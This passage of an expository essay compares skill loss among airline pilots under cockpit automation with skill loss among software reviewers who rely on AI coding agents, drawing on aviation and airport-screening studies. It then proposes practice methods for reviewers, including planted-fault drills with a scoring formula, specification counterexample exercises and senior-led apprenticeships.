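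In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers removed different parts of the automation and made instruments fail with the usual failure warnings switched off.

| Skill | Recent practice | Result in the simulator |
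|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand from the basic instruments | 2 of 16 did this at least sometimes | Pilots left the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases on arrival |
| Navigating without the flight computer | None | 15 of 16 made at least one significant error |
| Diagnosing a faulty altimeter | 7 of 16 practised puzzling readings at least sometimes in training | 13 of 16 diagnosed it |
| Diagnosing a faulty heading indicator | The same 7 | 9 of 16 diagnosed it |

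The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skills but not their cognitive ones. Some read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing.

The pilots had more trouble following up on a problem than noticing it. All 16 remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the cockpit's other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. A reviewer can fail in the same way by noticing that a line looks odd but approving it without running the code.

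Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill each had lost. They cite a 1971 experiment that did measure this, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

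Hand skills can also fade without practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues had counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, which may be why they found little more than rustiness.

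If software engineers are like pilots, they will lose the ability to work out why a payment failed sooner than they forget how to write a loop. Reviewers need that diagnostic ability far more. Unlike the pilots with their old navigation equipment, reviewers may still practise it at work if they trace what the code does instead of just approving it.

Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills have declined. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* reports a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their flying fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate on all five.

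### How aviation keeps pilots in practice

Regulators recommend practice in simulators and on ordinary flights. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises US airlines to train and assess manual flying, and to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit. The FAA had already added manoeuvres to the required training, including recovery from a stall and flying without a reliable speed reading. The guidance leaves the captain to decide when to practise, after considering weather, traffic and fatigue. It also warns airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

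EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, is more cautious about practising with passengers on board. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) recommends manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights, but advises airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. Neither document is binding.

Pilots don't always follow this advice. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. One reason is that airlines record flight data and flag unusual deviations. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid manual flying so as not to trigger an alert. RASG-PA advises airlines to tolerate larger deviations from pilots who are practising and to dispel the fear of punishment.

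The group also cites research by Puentes, who wrote that flying skill had returned "up to 75 percent" after as little as five minutes' practice. Short refreshers may therefore be enough to restore a skill that someone once had, though they can't do this for beginners who never learned it.

### Which methods programmers have tried

A software company could copy several of these methods, and engineers have proposed others. The table shows which evidence comes from programmers and which comes from other kinds of work.

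| Method | Closest evidence from programmers | Evidence from other work |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Engineers who coded by hand learned more about a new library | Pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely |
| Writing the riskiest parts by hand | People found more errors in code they had written themselves | Little that fits |
| Predicting what a change will do | None | Pilots whose minds wandered less made fewer navigation errors |
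| Drills with planted faults | None as training, though researchers have used planted faults to test people | Airport screening and laboratory searches |
| Criticising flawed specifications | None as training, though people are known to be poor at it | Little that fits |
| Apprenticeship | Interviews and opinion | Supervised training in nursing |

None of these studies trained code reviewers by one of the six methods and then measured whether they found more faults. The case for each method therefore depends on how well its mechanism fits code review and how easy it is to try.

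### Coding by hand on purpose

An engineer might switch off the agent one morning a week and fix a bug alone. Tracing the cause, guessing wrong and trying again exercises the kind of reasoning the pilots had lost.

A morning is a tenth of the working week, but the team may lose less than a tenth of its output. If review is already the bottleneck, writing fewer changes won't delay any releases. The team will lose more output if the morning is taken from review time.

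The FAA's objection to quotas applies here too, since nobody knows how many hours of coding a reviewer needs. Reviewers could also spend a fixed "no AI" day on the wrong work. Coding routine forms practises a skill they barely use, whereas an hour investigating a puzzling failure would be closer to their job.

Productivity measures could discourage engineers from practising without the agent, just as flight data discourages pilots from flying by hand. If a manager counts merged changes, an engineer has a good reason to keep the agent on. A team that wants people to practise would have to leave practice hours out of its figures.

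A team could instead have people write only its riskiest code. They would then thoroughly understand the parts where a fault would do most harm, and the experiment by Oertel and colleagues suggests that they would also find errors in those parts more easily. But as practice, this goes against the advice to pilots, which is to fly by hand in good weather. An engineer who doesn't realise how much skill they have lost could make harmful mistakes in code that moves customers' money, and the agent may write that code better.

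One compromise is for the engineer and the agent to write the critical function separately. The team runs both versions on the same inputs, investigates every difference and ships the better one. Because this means writing the function twice, the team could do it only for a small amount of code.

### Predicting what a change will do

Pilots are supposed to follow the flight computer's work closely. When it calculates where to start the descent, the crew makes a rough calculation of its own. A reviewer can do something similar by writing down what they expect the changed code to do with an awkward input, then running the code with that input.

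Suppose a shop takes 10 percent off orders of £50 or more, and an agent adds a way to remove items after payment. A customer orders goods worth £60, pays £54 and removes a £20 item. The remaining £40 order no longer qualifies for the discount. A reviewer who thinks the code recalculates the whole order predicts a refund of £14, but the program refunds £18, the discounted price of the item.

The reviewer learns within seconds that they misread the code. They have also found a question to ask the shop, which may not have decided whether customers keep the discount. If the reviewer had run the program without first predicting the result, £18 might have looked reasonable.

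In *Don't Outsource the Learning*, Osmani (2026) proposes similar habits. He suggests that engineers write two or three sentences on what they think is wrong before asking a model to fix a bug. He also suggests that they occasionally try to recreate a piece of the model's code from scratch to see how much ability they have lost. He cites an experiment in which people who had a language model from the start of a task made worse decisions, even when they did the rest of the work themselves. He doesn't report any test of the habits.

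The study of pilots gives indirect support for prediction. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. But weak skills may have caused the mind wandering rather than the reverse, and the researchers weren't sure that people can learn to monitor automation better. Prediction may help by giving a reviewer something to do besides watch. For 12 changes a week, at five minutes each, it would take an hour.

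### False guns in real luggage

Airport security has the most developed system of planted faults. While a screener examines an X-ray of a passenger's bag, the machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was planted. The screener then looks at the bag again without the picture, in case it also contains a real threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get hardly any feedback.

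Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of these images also did better in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The share of planted images a screener catches is therefore a useful measure of real skill, although screeners at one airport had judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

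Airports train security screeners with computer exercises away from the checkpoint, and the results vary by product. One program that adjusted its difficulty to each person greatly improved detection within six months, while two simpler programs improved it little or not at all.

Planted targets can also help people find real ones, at least in the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of the real searches. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that each contained a T and were followed by feedback, students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms.

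In a later experiment, the students looked for two letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Further tests suggested that planting a target works by making people expect it more often, and that feedback alone isn't enough. Planting only missing password checks might therefore make reviewers better at spotting those but do little to help them find other flaws.

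A team could plant faults among its real changes, as airports plant fake threats among real bags, but it would have to make sure none of them shipped. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Reviewers who trusted their agents a little less might do no harm, but they might also waste hours looking for planted faults that weren't there. Drills kept separate from real changes avoid both problems.

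### A drill with 20 changes

Suppose each of the shop's engineers receives 20 small changes to a copy of its code, and 6 of the changes contain a planted fault. The faults should be of different kinds, and the automated tests should miss all of them, since reviewers seldom see faults that the tests catch.

| Planted fault | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Free delivery for orders "over £50" starts at exactly £50 | An order of exactly £50 |
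| A cancelled order refunds a voucher as cash | An order paid partly by voucher |
| The invoice page no longer checks who is asking | A second customer opening the same link |
| A short pause hides a clash between two payments instead of preventing it | Two payments at once on a slow computer |
| The code and its new test both add tax twice | Working out the tax by hand |
| A postcondition for a list of unpaid orders accepts an empty list | Any customer with an unpaid order |

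Some of the 14 sound changes should look suspicious, such as one that retries a payment exactly three times because that is the bank's limit. The organisers give reviewers the bank's rule and anything else they would normally know about the shop. They vary the number of faults each time and don't reveal it, so that nobody stops looking after finding six.

Engineers work without an AI reviewer's comments, but they can run the program. Bainbridge noted that still pictures are enough to teach people to recognise faults that show in a control panel's steady state, but not faults that appear as changes over time. The clash between payments is a fault of the second kind, and a reviewer might never see it by reading the changed lines.

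After each verdict, the engineer immediately sees whether it was right and, for a faulty change, an input that makes the program fail. At ten minutes per change, the drill takes three hours and twenty minutes, so most teams would want to split it up.

Counting only the faults that people catch would reward those who object to everything. The score should therefore subtract the share of sound changes that they reject:

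```text
score = faulty changes rejected ÷ 6 − sound changes rejected ÷ 14
```

| Reviewer | Faulty changes rejected (of 6) | Sound changes rejected (of 14) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin (average result) | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 0.19 |

Ben caught five of the six faults, but he rejected 14 of the 20 changes. Someone who rejected 14 at random would catch at least five faults 39 percent of the time, so his result is weak evidence of skill. Ana caught four faults and rejected only six changes. Someone who rejected six at random would catch at least four faults about 4 percent of the time.

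Ben might also have rejected a faulty change for the wrong reason, such as a badly named variable. The drill should therefore require a reason for each rejection and include a separate count of the faults each person correctly identified.

Six faults are far too few for ranking people. Buser and colleagues measured a score's *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences and not luck. At the airport, about 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication of someone's ability. A standard formula estimates the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

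```text
new reliability = k × old ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old)

for 6 images instead of 100, k = 0.06:
0.06 × 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.94 × 0.7) ≈ 0.12
```

If scores on code were as reliable as scores on luggage, only 12 percent of the variation in engineers' scores on a drill's six faults would reflect real differences between them. Engineers would need 17 drills, or about 57 hours, to reach 100 faults. Buser and colleagues cite advice that a score should have a reliability of at least 0.8 before it has consequences for anyone, which would take about 170 faults. Scores on code may be more or less reliable than scores on luggage, but a manager who used one drill to decide who may approve changes would be choosing mostly by luck.

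The drill is better suited to teaching, but a company can also pool its engineers' results to see which kinds of fault they overlook. If 25 of 30 engineers miss the voucher fault, for example, the company learns that its reviewers tend to overlook that kind. They will probably do worse at work than in the drill, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

Repeating the same faults would soon make the drill useless. Among the Boeing 747 pilots, those who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that the pilots' training covered only a few familiar failures. A team could draw new faults from its own past changes that reviewers approved but that later caused an incident. Anthropic uses such changes to test its AI reviewer.

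### Finding the flaw in a specification

Teams that approve specifications instead of code need a different exercise. Experience didn't help the programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested, which suggests that ordinary programming is not a good way to learn how to review specifications.

In the exercise, people don't say whether a specification looks right. They have to produce an example that breaks it. Suppose a customer cancels a £40 order in time, and the specification reads:

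```text
the refund is no more than the customer paid
```

A refund of £0 satisfies this rule, so the rule is incomplete. The learner offers that example and tries a repair:

```text
the refund equals what the customer paid
```

Now suppose the shop had already paid back £10 because the parcel was late. The correct refund is £30, but the new rule rejects it, so the repair has made the specification unsound. A computer can check each example immediately if someone has written down the correct refunds in advance.

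Kaufman and colleagues found that people mostly used such counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had. Requiring a counterexample every time might teach people to look for one before they trust their first impression. A company could prepare a dozen of these exercises in a day or so. It is unknown whether people would then do better with a long specification for a real product.

### Fewer places for beginners

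All these exercises are easier for people who already know how to program. Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators applies to software if companies stop hiring the beginners who would later become senior reviewers.

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman (2026) cite labour data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI, including software development, fell by about 13 percent after the release of GPT-4, while senior roles grew. They argue that this happened because agents multiply the output of engineers who can already judge code, but slow down beginners, who can't tell when the agent is wrong. A company that looks only at this year's output will therefore hire seniors and automate the work of juniors.

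The timing of the drop in entry-level technology hiring doesn't prove that AI caused it. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, point out that economic conditions and waves of layoffs that predated generative AI and were unrelated to it also reduced hiring. Nearly all of the 13 interns and junior developers they interviewed in Brazil thought the profession had become harder to enter, but some blamed a generally tight market and only two explicitly blamed AI.

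How long the shortage of reviewers lasts depends on why companies stopped hiring beginners. If the cause is the economy, hiring will resume when the economy improves, but a recovery won't help if agents have made beginners unprofitable.

Those 13 people also described how they learn. Most decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," one said. Another made an exception on a financial project and let AI write a business rule that they didn't understand. The client noticed an error, and the team had to roll back operations.

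The rule is sensible, but it leaves beginners with a problem that Bastos and Ribeiro call the "formative paradox". Employers now want people who can judge code, and people used to learn to do that by writing code. Participants commonly gave AI tasks such as writing tests, debugging and reading existing code, all of which would be good practice for a future reviewer.

Several participants protected their learning by doing some tasks by hand or refusing to use code they didn't understand. Nearly all said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that it had happened to them. The researchers recruited this small group largely through personal contacts and didn't test their skills. The participants may be as mistaken about themselves as the pilots who thought they still flew well.

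### Learning under a senior engineer

Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to keep hiring beginners and accept that doing so will reduce output at first. They propose that each beginner work on a real product under a *preceptor*, a senior engineer trained to teach. One preceptor would take three to five beginners for at least a year. The beginners would be there mainly to learn, unlike the juniors in a traditional team, who they say may number ten per technical lead and are there mainly to add capacity.

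One of their examples shows what a preceptor could teach. A program crashed because of a *race condition*, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and the result depends on which part reaches it first. The agent responded by adding a pause, like the one in the sample drill. The pause only hid the fault, but a beginner might have accepted it once the tests stopped failing. In another case, an experienced engineer had the agent add pauses to make the crash happen more reliably, so that they could find its cause.

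Beginners would take part in prompting, debugging and review while the preceptor explained decisions that experts usually make silently. The coding assistant would have a learning mode in which it asks questions before writing code, and the preceptor could read beginners' conversations with it to find gaps in their knowledge. This resembles the ways of using AI that were associated with better learning in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Osmani says such modes already exist, but that almost nobody uses them for production work.

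Reading the conversations could backfire. Pilots fly less by hand because someone may examine the data, and similarly, a beginner who knows that a senior engineer will read every question may stop asking naive ones or ask them in another tool. But preceptors need some way to see what beginners don't understand, because seniors now hear less of it. In 12 of the 13 interviews by Bastos and Ribeiro, participants no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI answered that, and instead asked about design and business rules. These are better questions, but a senior who hears only those may not notice when a beginner has misunderstood something basic.

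InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes the proposal as a peer-reviewed opinion piece. Russinovich and Hanselman do not report having tested it. They work for Microsoft, which sells coding assistants, though they are asking employers to spend money on people as well as on tools.

The main drawback is how much of senior engineers' time this training takes. A preceptor who spent three hours a week with each of five beginners would spend 15 hours a week on training, and teams already rely on these engineers for review. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites records from software teams in which time spent on code review had risen by 441 percent.

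Companies also have a reason to let others pay for this training. A beginner who becomes a good reviewer after a year or more can leave for a competitor, which can offer a higher salary because it paid for none of the training. Hospitals have the same incentive with nurses, but they aren't allowed to put an untrained nurse in charge of a ward. No comparable rule stops a software company from letting someone approve changes they don't understand.
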